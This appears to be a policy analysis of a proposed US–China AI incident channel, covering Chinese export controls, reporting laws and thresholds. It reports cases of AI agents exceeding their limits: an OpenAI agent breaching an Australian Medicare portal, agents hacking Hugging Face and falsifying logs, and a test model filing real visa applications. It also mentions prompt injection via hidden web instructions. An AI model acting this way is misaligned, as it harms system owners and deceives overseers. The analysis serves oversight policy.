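The Congress elected on 3 November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027. Bills that the present Congress has not passed will lapse then and have to be reintroduced. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law on AI needs either his support or many Republican votes against him. A treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate.

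Congress could still plausibly pass a narrow law. Trump has talked of "joint guardrails" with Xi, and if he wants credit for them, he has a reason to ask Congress for the means to carry them out. Six leading companies have accepted internal controls and outside audits in principle. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework, arguing that the government can contribute classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company has. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cautions that the blueprint's most important measures, including severe-risk tests, audits and conditions on federal purchases, depend on earlier steps that OpenAI does not spell out. That is a good reason to begin with a duty that requires less preparation.

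Incident reporting is the best candidate for a legal duty, because Congress can require it without first settling how to test a model or license a release. Until Congress does, an American president should promise Beijing only that his officials will pass on what they know. He could learn more by ordering companies to report under the Defense Production Act, but he should not guarantee Beijing that they will report, since his successor could revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

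## Give Chinese developers a duty to comply

Beijing can impose a duty on Chinese developers without a two-thirds vote in a senate, and no Chinese court is likely to overrule it if they object. But officials can have the power to demand a report without knowing what to ask for or how to check the answer. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, accept part of the argument, often made by foreigners, that Beijing can simply order its developers to keep whatever it promises. They write that China's government, unlike America's, faces no political obstacles, and that it has already built a substantial regulatory structure. They also find, however, that Chinese developers, like American ones, do not currently supply the information an incident channel would need.

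### Documented controls and presumed ones

The best-known Chinese developers include two large technology groups, Alibaba and ByteDance, and three start-ups, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Beijing can decide who else may own such companies, as it did with Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents and had moved to Singapore.

Meta signed a deal to buy Manus in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, the Commerce Ministry reviewed the sale, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, then led a security review. In March 2026, according to the South Korean site OhmyNews, the authorities summoned Manus's chief executive and chief scientist and barred them from leaving China. Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* reports that the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion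 purchase in April.

Beijing could still act against the company after it moved to Singapore. But the decision came about four months after the deal and was meant to keep technology under Chinese control, which is easier than making a developer test a model or disclose an accident. The travel ban applied to two people in a dispute over a sale, so it does not show that every Chinese AI engineer needs permission to go abroad.

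Beijing also controls what chatbots may say to the public. Developers must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before releasing it publicly. Mint's *China is worried AI threatens party rule* describes rules from November 2025 that require developers to filter politically sensitive material out of their training data and to pass an ideological test before release. They must also label AI-generated text and images so that officials can trace them. The authorities said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI content during a three-month campaign.

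Chinese developers are therefore used to a government test before release, which American federal law does not require. But the test mainly covers political content. Matt Sheehan told Mint that in recent tests, Chinese chatbots questioned in English could be easier than American ones to trick into giving dangerous information, such as how to build a bomb. A model can therefore pass the Chinese government's test and still pose the risks that an agreement with Washington is meant to reduce.

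Other controls are more often assumed than shown to exist. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to support state intelligence work, but this duty does not provide a safety regulator with regular reports. Foreign commentators still often cite the law as proof that Beijing can get anything it wants from a company.

Commentators also point to Communist Party committees inside companies and shares held by state investors, either of which could give officials information and influence. But a committee or shareholding does not prove that officials have used it to delay a model or obtain a developer's logs. Washington would do better to ask for a published rule that binds developers than to rely on influence it cannot observe.

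### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October 2026, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement 48 to add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Exports of 14 would be banned, and exports of the other 26 would need a licence. Twenty-three of the entries concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

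The bans would cover AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). They would also cover models trained on "core data" (China's most sensitive official data category) and high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. Companies would need a licence to export certain chip designs, AI tools for finding software flaws, and the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights and source code.

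A model falls into this last group if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations), if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had met the computing threshold by 20 October, since the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had met the parameter threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but none of the four came from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

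More models will soon qualify. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The top-ten test is also broad. Safety is one of its measures, so a model could need a licence for ranking among the ten safest in the world, and the ministries did not say whose rankings count.

The Commerce Ministry presented the AI entries partly as a safety measure. Its spokesman told Xinhua that the malicious-code tools could threaten both China and humanity if non-state actors obtained them. Sullivan's worry about terrorists is similar, so the two governments' interests overlap here. But the catalogue also serves China's commercial and diplomatic interests. ChinaTalk points out that the technologies added in recent years are mainly ones for which the rest of the world depends on China,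 such as rare-earth processing. American officials will therefore suspect that China is seeking leverage, much as Beijing suspects that American export controls are meant to hold back Chinese industry.

Whether a company needs a licence would depend on how it supplies the model. The Commerce Ministry's published answers make the main test whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For a model that requires a licence, the proposal would work like this:

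| How the company supplies the model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export |
| A lighter version runs on the customer's own device | Not an export |
| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs the model | An export that needs a licence |
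| The company publishes the weights for the first time | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence |
| Someone abroad downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The first row shows a serious gap in keeping dangerous models from criminals. A foreign hacker could use a restricted Chinese model through an ordinary account, and the developer would not need an export licence to serve him. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, cut off foreign users even though they received none of Anthropic's code. A licence requirement also would not, by itself, oblige a Chinese developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or report an incident.

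### Registration now, a catalogue later

One part of Announcement 48 took effect when the ministries published it. Until the revised catalogue is in force, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The rule on foreign owners would cover another case like Manus. Companies must also register exports they had begun but not completed by 16 October.

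Companies judge for themselves whether the registration rule covers them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that having to register a technology does not mean it is already banned or subject to a licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license. If so, the Chinese government was not yet sure what its companies were exporting.

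The catalogue does not appear to be final. The public comment period closed on 15 November. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published on 1 December, says the ministries have yet to settle the catalogue's scope, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still calls it a proposal. Law firms sometimes write such notes weeks before publishing them, but there is no public sign of a final version.

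The date is hard to predict from past revisions. The ministry took about a year to finalise a draft that it published in December 2022. But in August 2020 it added AI technologies to the catalogue three weeks after Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Beijing can move quickly when it wants to stop a foreign government from forcing a sale, but it has taken longer this time, when the rules affect a whole industry that it wants to grow.

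### Whether publishing open weights is an export

The Commerce Ministry's answers strongly suggest that open-sourcing technology would count as exporting it. They list open-sourcing among the technology exports that would qualify for automatic licences, which companies could obtain almost as soon as they applied. OhmyNews reads the proposal the same way. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the controls would apply only to the first release.

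The registration rule now in force is less clear, because its list of activities does not mention publication. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. Akin concludes that the range of activities companies must register is still unsettled.

Companies may already be registering open releases. According to a commentary on 凤凰网, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered without difficulty and completed "open-sourcing and overseas licensing". The commentary does not specify which company did which. It came from Yuyuan Tantian, which IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* identifies as an account run by the state broadcaster, so its author had a reason to make the rules look easy to follow. But if the report is right, at least one developer thought it wise to register before publishing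 weights.

An automatic licence would give the government useful notice of a release, but it would not be a safety check. A model that could help terrorists might leave China as quickly as a harmless one. Technologies on the banned list would not qualify for automatic licences, but Akin reports that the exemption for public technology covers every AI entry, including the bans. The export rules would therefore stop applying to a banned tool once someone had published it. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive for companies to rush out their largest models before the rules become final.

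A US–China agreement on testing should therefore define "release" itself and include the first publication of weights in that definition. If it borrowed the catalogue's definition of an export, it would not cover models that foreigners use through an interface, and its coverage would change whenever the Commerce Ministry revised the catalogue.

### What officials have asked developers to do

The CAC has recently begun to regulate more than political content. Lee and Hedlin report that it has demanded controls on how models behave, ways to trace models, safety tests, and safeguards against system vulnerabilities and loss of control. In July 2026 China also introduced separate measures on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao (2026) interprets these measures as a shift from broad principles to detailed rules based on risk.

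Loss of control is the most relevant of these subjects to the incident channel. A developer would have to prevent incidents like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. If the CAC enforced its demands, Beijing could cite them as evidence that it was taking reasonable measures under a best-efforts clause. But the CAC would still need to define loss of control of an agent and find people who could tell whether a developer's safeguards worked.

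Officials have also discussed limits on releases directly with developers. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which covered closed and open models, including some unreleased ones. Mint adds that officials considered new restrictions on who could fund AI start-ups, and worried that others might use Anthropic's Mythos model to find software weaknesses and exploit them against China. Lee and Hedlin say that officials from the CAC and the NDRC have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

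Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) found that the Chinese government had not yet made any decisions. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

The October draft was nearer the mild end of the options reported in July. It did not restrict foreign access through interfaces, and it offered automatic licences for open releases. According to Yuyuan Tantian, two lawyers involved in the consultations said that the ministries had kept adjusting the AI entries for months and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. This is a friendly account, and it cannot prove that the companies caused the change. But it is consistent with how the October text differs from the July options, and it suggests that Beijing bargains with its developers more than is commonly claimed.

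The bargaining also took about four months, from Beijing's first reported talks to a draft. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, stopped Fable 5 with a sudden order three days after its release. Beijing could probably halt a single model just as fast in an emergency, but in this case it consulted the industry.

### What the companies have promised by themselves

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect their data and systems, and be more open about how their models work. As with the Seoul pledges, there is no legal penalty for breaking these promises.

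DeepSeek, one of the signatories, has since published safety tests of its R1 model in the material accompanying a September 2025 article in *Nature*. Z.ai, another signatory, has gone further on release decisions, through a framework it is developing with Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. Lee and Hedlin describe its three zones. Z.ai would publish a green-zone model in full. It would release a yellow-zone model in stages, give access only to approved researchers, or keep the weights to itself and let customers use the model through an interface while evaluators examined it. It would suspend the release of a red-zone model pending a review.

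This framework addresses the main weakness of the export draft by tying openness to danger instead of size or rank. Z.ai had missed the Paris deadline for publishing a safety framework, so this is progress. But the framework is at an early stage, and it would protect people only if Z.ai put its own models in the right zone. If Z.ai held back a yellow-zone model, it could lose users to a Chinese rival that published a similar one. The CAC could remove that disadvantage within China by requiring every developer to use the same zones and having someone outside the company check the classification.

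### Who in Beijing would give the order

It is unclear which Chinese agency would do that. Lee and Hedlin list the CAC, the NDRC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Science and Technology among the bodies that share oversight of AI. The Commerce Ministry controls technology exports and has announced and helped run the AI talks with Washington, but it does not set the CAC's safety rules. He Lifeng, as a vice-premier, is senior enough to bring the agencies together, but after a break-in by a Chinese agent they would still have to agree on who questions the developer and who tells Washington.

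None of these agencies has a specific mandate to test frontier models. The United States has a body that does, the Commerce Department's CAISI, although Lee and Hedlin put its budget at only $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. They say that some Chinese agencies lack technical skill and that many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes. Those institutes cannot demand access to a company's best models, inspect its internal logs or order it to change anything. An order from Xi would not by itself give the agencies the expertise they lack.

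Lee and Hedlin propose that the CAC set safety expectations and reporting procedures, technical bodies develop the tests, and the NDRC consider the effects on investment. This is a sensible division of labour, but one office would still need to receive incident reports and have the power to make the other agencies respond. Otherwise, a developer could report an incident to the CAC without the officials who communicate with Washington learning of it.

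Testing also needs computing power, which is scarce in China. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the shortage as a managed condition rather than a crisis, but notes that developers spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Lee and Hedlin say that companies, outside evaluators and government agencies all have too little computing power for safety tests. Testing uses chips and engineers that a developer would otherwise put into its next model.

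Pressure for economic growth has the same effect. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Beijing promotes technology as a source of growth when it feels behind and tightens control when it feels strong. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made the leadership more confident while the economy remained weak, so the pressure to tighten control conflicted with the pressure to promote growth for the first time since 2017. Meanwhile, the central government urged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. A local official who has just installed a city's new AI system has little reason to welcome an order to switch it off or an inspection of its failures.

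Strict controls on release would also make it harder for Chinese developers to win foreign customers. ChinaTalk argues that they have gained trust and users around the world by publishing their weights, at some cost in revenue. Beijing has its own reasons to support open models, which Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says help China cope with American chip controls, create demand for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July. The Commerce Ministry has promised members easier access to technology, which would be hard to reconcile with a broad commitment to Washington to withhold the best models.

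### What Beijing could carry out before Washington

China has an advantage on incident notice. Its cybersecurity rules already set deadlines for companies to report cyber incidents, and the CAC could extend them to AI agents with a new rule that could take effect at once, as export registration did. American bills on AI incident reporting have stalled in Congress. The CAC could also add tests for cyber and biological dangers to the checks that public chatbots already undergo. It could write that requirement within weeks, but good tests would take much longer to develop, and the United States may be ahead there because it already has a testing body.

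Beijing could ban exports of malicious-code tools as soon as it finalised the catalogue, but it could not recall models already downloaded abroad. If it promised to keep every dangerous Chinese model from foreign criminals, it would need controls on interface access, which the Commerce Ministry has chosen not to propose. The promise would also conflict with Beijing's support for open weights.

China could easily accept a training cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because no released Chinese model has reached that level. The cap would restrict American developers first, so the US government would be unlikely to agree. Promises about nuclear launch or military hacking, which depend on orders to the armed forces, give neither country an advantage.

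Where Beijing can act faster than Washington, it can also reverse its decisions faster and with less public argument. Anthropic's lawsuits put much of its dispute with the Department of War into court records that Chinese officials can read. A similar dispute between the CAC and DeepSeek would probably stay private. If Beijing promises to make its developers report incidents, American negotiators should ask it to publish the rule, name the office that receives the reports and disclose the penalties it imposes.

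## Get incident reports from companies to the other government

A reporting law in Washington or a new rule from the CAC would get incident reports only to the developer's own government. The incident channel also depends on someone noticing the incident and someone deciding to tell a rival about it.

### The six steps

When a company owns the model, a warning has to pass through six steps:

1. An employee or a monitoring program notices that a model has done something it should not have done.
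2. Staff pass the news up to people senior enough to act on it, usually executives and lawyers as well as engineers.
3. The company reports to an authority in its own country.
4. Officials there judge whether the incident is serious enough for the channel.
5. They take out anything the other government should not learn, such as trade secrets or software flaws that nobody has repaired.
6. They send the notice, and someone at the other end reads it.

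A military that loses a missile in effect starts at the third step, because the officer who notices the loss already works for the government and has orders to report it. The remaining steps can still take days. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022 and did not admit the mistake until 11 March, although the two armies had a hotline. Pakistan's air force had tracked the missile on radar and knew where it came from, whereas the victim of an AI agent may not know which company, or even which country, to ask.

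### What Lee and Hedlin say is missing

In October 2026 Lee and Hedlin argued that companies in neither country currently supply the information the channel would need, and that this is a more urgent problem than how the two governments use the channel. No federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills on the subject, including the AI Incident Reporting Act and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress, and the White House Accord sets no reporting deadline. China's difficulty is that the agencies that can give orders are separate from the institutes that have the expertise. Open weights make reporting harder in both countries, because a developer that has published a model sees much less of what people do with it and may never learn of an incident.

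Lee and Hedlin want the White House to publish its framework for testing frontier models and make it binding, or work with Congress to pass something like the FRONTIER Act. Triolo also recommends establishing domestic reporting rules before setting a threshold for notices abroad. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds.

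Lee and Hedlin are right that neither government can count on receiving the information, but they understate how much there is. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents that no law clearly required them to disclose, though each company chose what to report and when. A channel can also help before the reporting laws exist, because a government whose networks have been attacked can use it to ask the other government about the attack.

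### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public files. Most accounts use the US date, 18 June. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but OpenAI's later testimony and the Australian government's documents both point to June.

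Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed day by day from the documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and testing runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. That was 84 days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, or 83 if both dates are on Australian time. OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done for the first 54 of those 83 days, but it knew for the remaining 29 and did not tell Australia.

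The message was then delayed at the receiving end because OpenAI had sent it to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia confirmed the security flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

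If the portal had been Chinese, the earliest Washington could have used the channel was around 12 August, when OpenAI had the facts on file. Beijing might have noticed the intruder before then and drawn its own conclusions. It might equally have missed the breach, as Australia's security agencies did until OpenAI reported it.

OpenAI has since changed its position on when to disclose breaches. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). He promised that OpenAI would immediately notify anyone affected by a breach, and said it would support laws that make reporting mandatory.

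### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face took less time to explain, partly because the victim disclosed it first. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives OpenAI's chronology. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the attack had affected its data. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It announced this publicly on 21 July.

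American officials therefore could not have sent an accurate notice before 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. They might have sent one sooner if OpenAI had understood what it was seeing. The company conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates those signals to weeks before the breach. This suggests that the second step failed as well as the first.

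But the channel could have worked in the other direction on 16 July. By then Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not who was responsible, and it had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington whether an American system was behind the attack. American officials could then have asked the few companies that run agents on such a scale, and OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own agents three days before its monitoring tool raised the alert.

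An AI agreement should oblige each government to put the other's questions to its own developers and to reply within a fixed time, even if only to say that nobody knows yet. Questions from abroad helped after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet state owned the plant and knew about the explosion, but it announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish plant had detected the fallout and Swedish diplomats had asked Moscow about it.

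### Anthropic's visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which a model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, without breaking into any system. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October.

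If the form had belonged to China's foreign ministry, Washington could have notified it as soon as Anthropic spotted the applications, but that was up to five months after the first ones, in October at the latest. Another incident Anthropic disclosed shows more clearly how the delay divides between detection and reporting. In July one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so finding the mistake took about two months and reporting it took days.

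### How the legal deadlines compare

Existing reporting deadlines start when someone discovers the incident, so they don't limit how long discovery takes. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. China's rules on reporting cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour and most other companies four hours to report incidents above a set level of severity.

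Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI's email to Australia would have missed the 72-hour limit by almost four weeks and the 15-day limit by two. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI named its own agents within a day of identifying them, which would have met either limit.

However, California's and New York's laws might not have applied. California's law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York's final text borrows heavily from California's. The Medicare intrusion hurt nobody, so it probably falls outside both laws. There is a stronger case that the laws cover the Hugging Face incident, because the agents falsified logs. Reports under these laws also go to state offices.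 California's office may forward them to the federal government but does not have to, and neither state has a direct channel to Beijing.

China's rules have a different gap, because they apply mainly to the company whose network suffers the incident. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing could hear from the hospital within hours and then wait weeks for an explanation from Washington. If a Chinese agent did the same to an American hospital, its developer's network might be unaffected, and the rules do not clearly require the developer to report anything. For the channel to get such reports, the CAC would have to require them from the company whose system caused the incident.

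Nuclear power is a more encouraging comparison. After Chernobyl, governments agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which both the United States and China have joined. It covers privately owned plants as well as state-owned ones, and requires prompt notice of any radioactive release that could matter for safety in another country. Private companies own most American reactors and must contact the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, so private ownership need not delay a warning. But a nuclear regulator licenses every plant and stations inspectors there, and neighbouring countries can measure the fallout themselves. Neither government has comparable oversight of AI agents or a comparable way to detect incidents abroad.

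### What Washington set up in October

Anthropic's disclosures prompted the federal government to act. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage quickly. No statute backs this demand. As Lee and Hedlin point out, the Force is not a regulator, and someone else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

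At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force chose Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. His department can protect secrets and has its own cyber experts. But it is still defending in court its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, so Anthropic would be sending embarrassing information to its opponent in a lawsuit. Beijing may also be slower to trust reassurance from the American military. A civilian office would be better placed to receive the reports, and could bring in Michael's staff when an incident involved military systems.

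The day after that meeting, three agencies published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The guidance covers the first two steps in some detail. It advises companies to keep logs that nobody can quietly alter, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The Hugging Face agents' false logs show why companies need logs that can't be quietly altered.

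The agencies also defined two kinds of event they want companies to report. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises its operator's controls, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit this definition. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one. Companies can report both to NIST, the NSA and CISA. Once Michael's process is running, a developer may have several federal offices to choose from, and the government will need to say which of them passes information to Beijing.

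The definition works less well for an international notice because it depends on the cause. If an outsider misled the agent, for example by planting hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read, the guidance does not treat this as the primary cause of a control incident. That distinction helps engineers learn from failures, but the affected government sees the same intruder in its network either way. The developer may need weeks to determine the cause, and the first notice should go out before then.

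### Which incidents belong in the channel

American experts have made quite different suggestions about which incidents to report. Bessent's September proposal covered only national security events, while Triolo thinks the likely trigger is unauthorised access by an autonomous agent. Kyle Chan told VOA that he expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

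The table applies these ideas to the three cases, on the assumption that each had hit a target in the other country.

| Suggested test | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security event (Bessent) | Arguable | Probably | Probably not |
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since anyone may use the form |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Probably not | No |
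| Accident during AI research (Sisson) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Australia's experience shows that a test of "seriousness" can give different results for the same incident. Services Australia rated the Medicare incident low-impact. Nine days later, the prime minister told reporters that he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI. An American official who relied on a rating like the first would not have notified China, and a Chinese leader who reacted as the prime minister did would have seen the silence as a breach of faith.

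Chan's test would be the easiest to agree on and would produce few notices. But the harm an incident causes is a poor guide to how dangerous a misunderstanding of it could be. An agent that accidentally entered a missile-warning network and changed nothing would cause no damage, but it could still look like preparation for war. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes another possible trigger, an action by an autonomous system that the other side could misinterpret as an attack. This is much closer to the channel's purpose, although officials would have to guess how the other side would react.

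Triolo's test is clearer, because a developer can usually tell whether an agent entered a system without permission, but it might produce too many notices. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing, and OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If Beijing received a notice every week about some minor website, its officials might stop reading them carefully. Sisson's first category is wider still, since it could include accidents that never leave a laboratory. Her second is also too wide, because neither government will announce attacks it ordered itself.

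Drafters could set a low threshold for reporting incidents to a developer's own government and a higher one for reporting them to the other government. Developers would report every unauthorised entry into someone else's system to their own government. Within about three days of learning of an entry, officials would tell the other country if it had reached a government network or an essential service there. Sisson wants news of incidents involving nuclear command systems and similarly critical infrastructure to reach both leaders quickly, and three days would be far too long for those. Lesser incidents and near-misses could wait for a regular meeting.

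Godek and Elmgren have designed such a meeting in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Participants would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Company representatives would sit in the working groups. The format comes from the 1998 maritime agreement. Its annual review would be the most useful part for setting thresholds, since the two sides could compare the incidents they had reported with those they had not and adjust the thresholds.

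Companies should not decide whether an incident concerns national security. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. CryptoSlate, summarising a New York Times report, writes that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a national security threat and did not tell the FBI. They may have been right, but the FBI was in a much better position to find out.

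### Why companies hold back

Lawyers have good reason to worry about candid incident reports. As Hoefer notes, a useful report includes exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. An Australian inquiry, for example, is considering whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since the 1970s pilots have sent confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it did not involve an accident or a crime. Congress could similarly forbid courts and regulators to use an AI incident report as evidence against the company that sent it, while leaving the company liable for any damage. Congress should then also raise the penalty for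 not reporting, because otherwise a careful lawyer may still advise the company to wait.

A company planning to sell shares may also want to keep incidents quiet, although Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October and filed papers for a public share sale late that month. Once a company's shares trade publicly in the United States, it generally must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of concluding that investors would consider it important. If Washington took longer than that to clear a notice, Beijing could learn of the incident from a stock market filing. The victim may prefer secrecy too, as when a Services Australia official wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. The US–China agreement should therefore specify who may announce an incident, and when.

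Software flaws are the hardest thing to share. OpenAI told Australia which weakness its agent had found so that Services Australia could repair it. Giving China the same kind of information could be dangerous, because American hospitals or power companies might run the same software. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and American analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use the reports. Beijing also has reason to be suspicious, because the NSA kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it in 2017.

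The first notice can avoid most of this problem by reporting the intrusion without describing the flaw. It needs to state when the agent acted, which system it entered, whether it is still active, and that no official ordered the intrusion. The developer can separately tell the software's maker about the flaw, and the maker can repair it for customers in both countries. Officials would have to choose between keeping the flaw secret and ending the attack only if the intrusion were still going on and the victim could not stop it without the details.

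Some companies will object to a rival state reading even that much. On 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. China called the accusation groundless. A Chinese developer might reasonably fear that a report about its model would be used as evidence for another accusation, while an American developer would worry about revealing what an unreleased model can do.

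Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two governments protect sensitive information. They could give the developer a short period, perhaps a day, to mark what it considers secret, and leave the final decision to officials. If the developer could veto the notice, the channel would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

### The other end of the line

By mid-November the two governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, either at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Someone should be on duty day and night who can call both a developer's engineers and a minister. Otherwise a notice could sit unread, as OpenAI's email did in Canberra.

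Beijing may also choose not to answer. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, points out that the two countries set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a military one in 2008, but that China has ignored such lines during crises, including the 2023 dispute over its spy balloon. He proposes an agreement modelled on the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which required each to tell the other about accidents with nuclear weapons.

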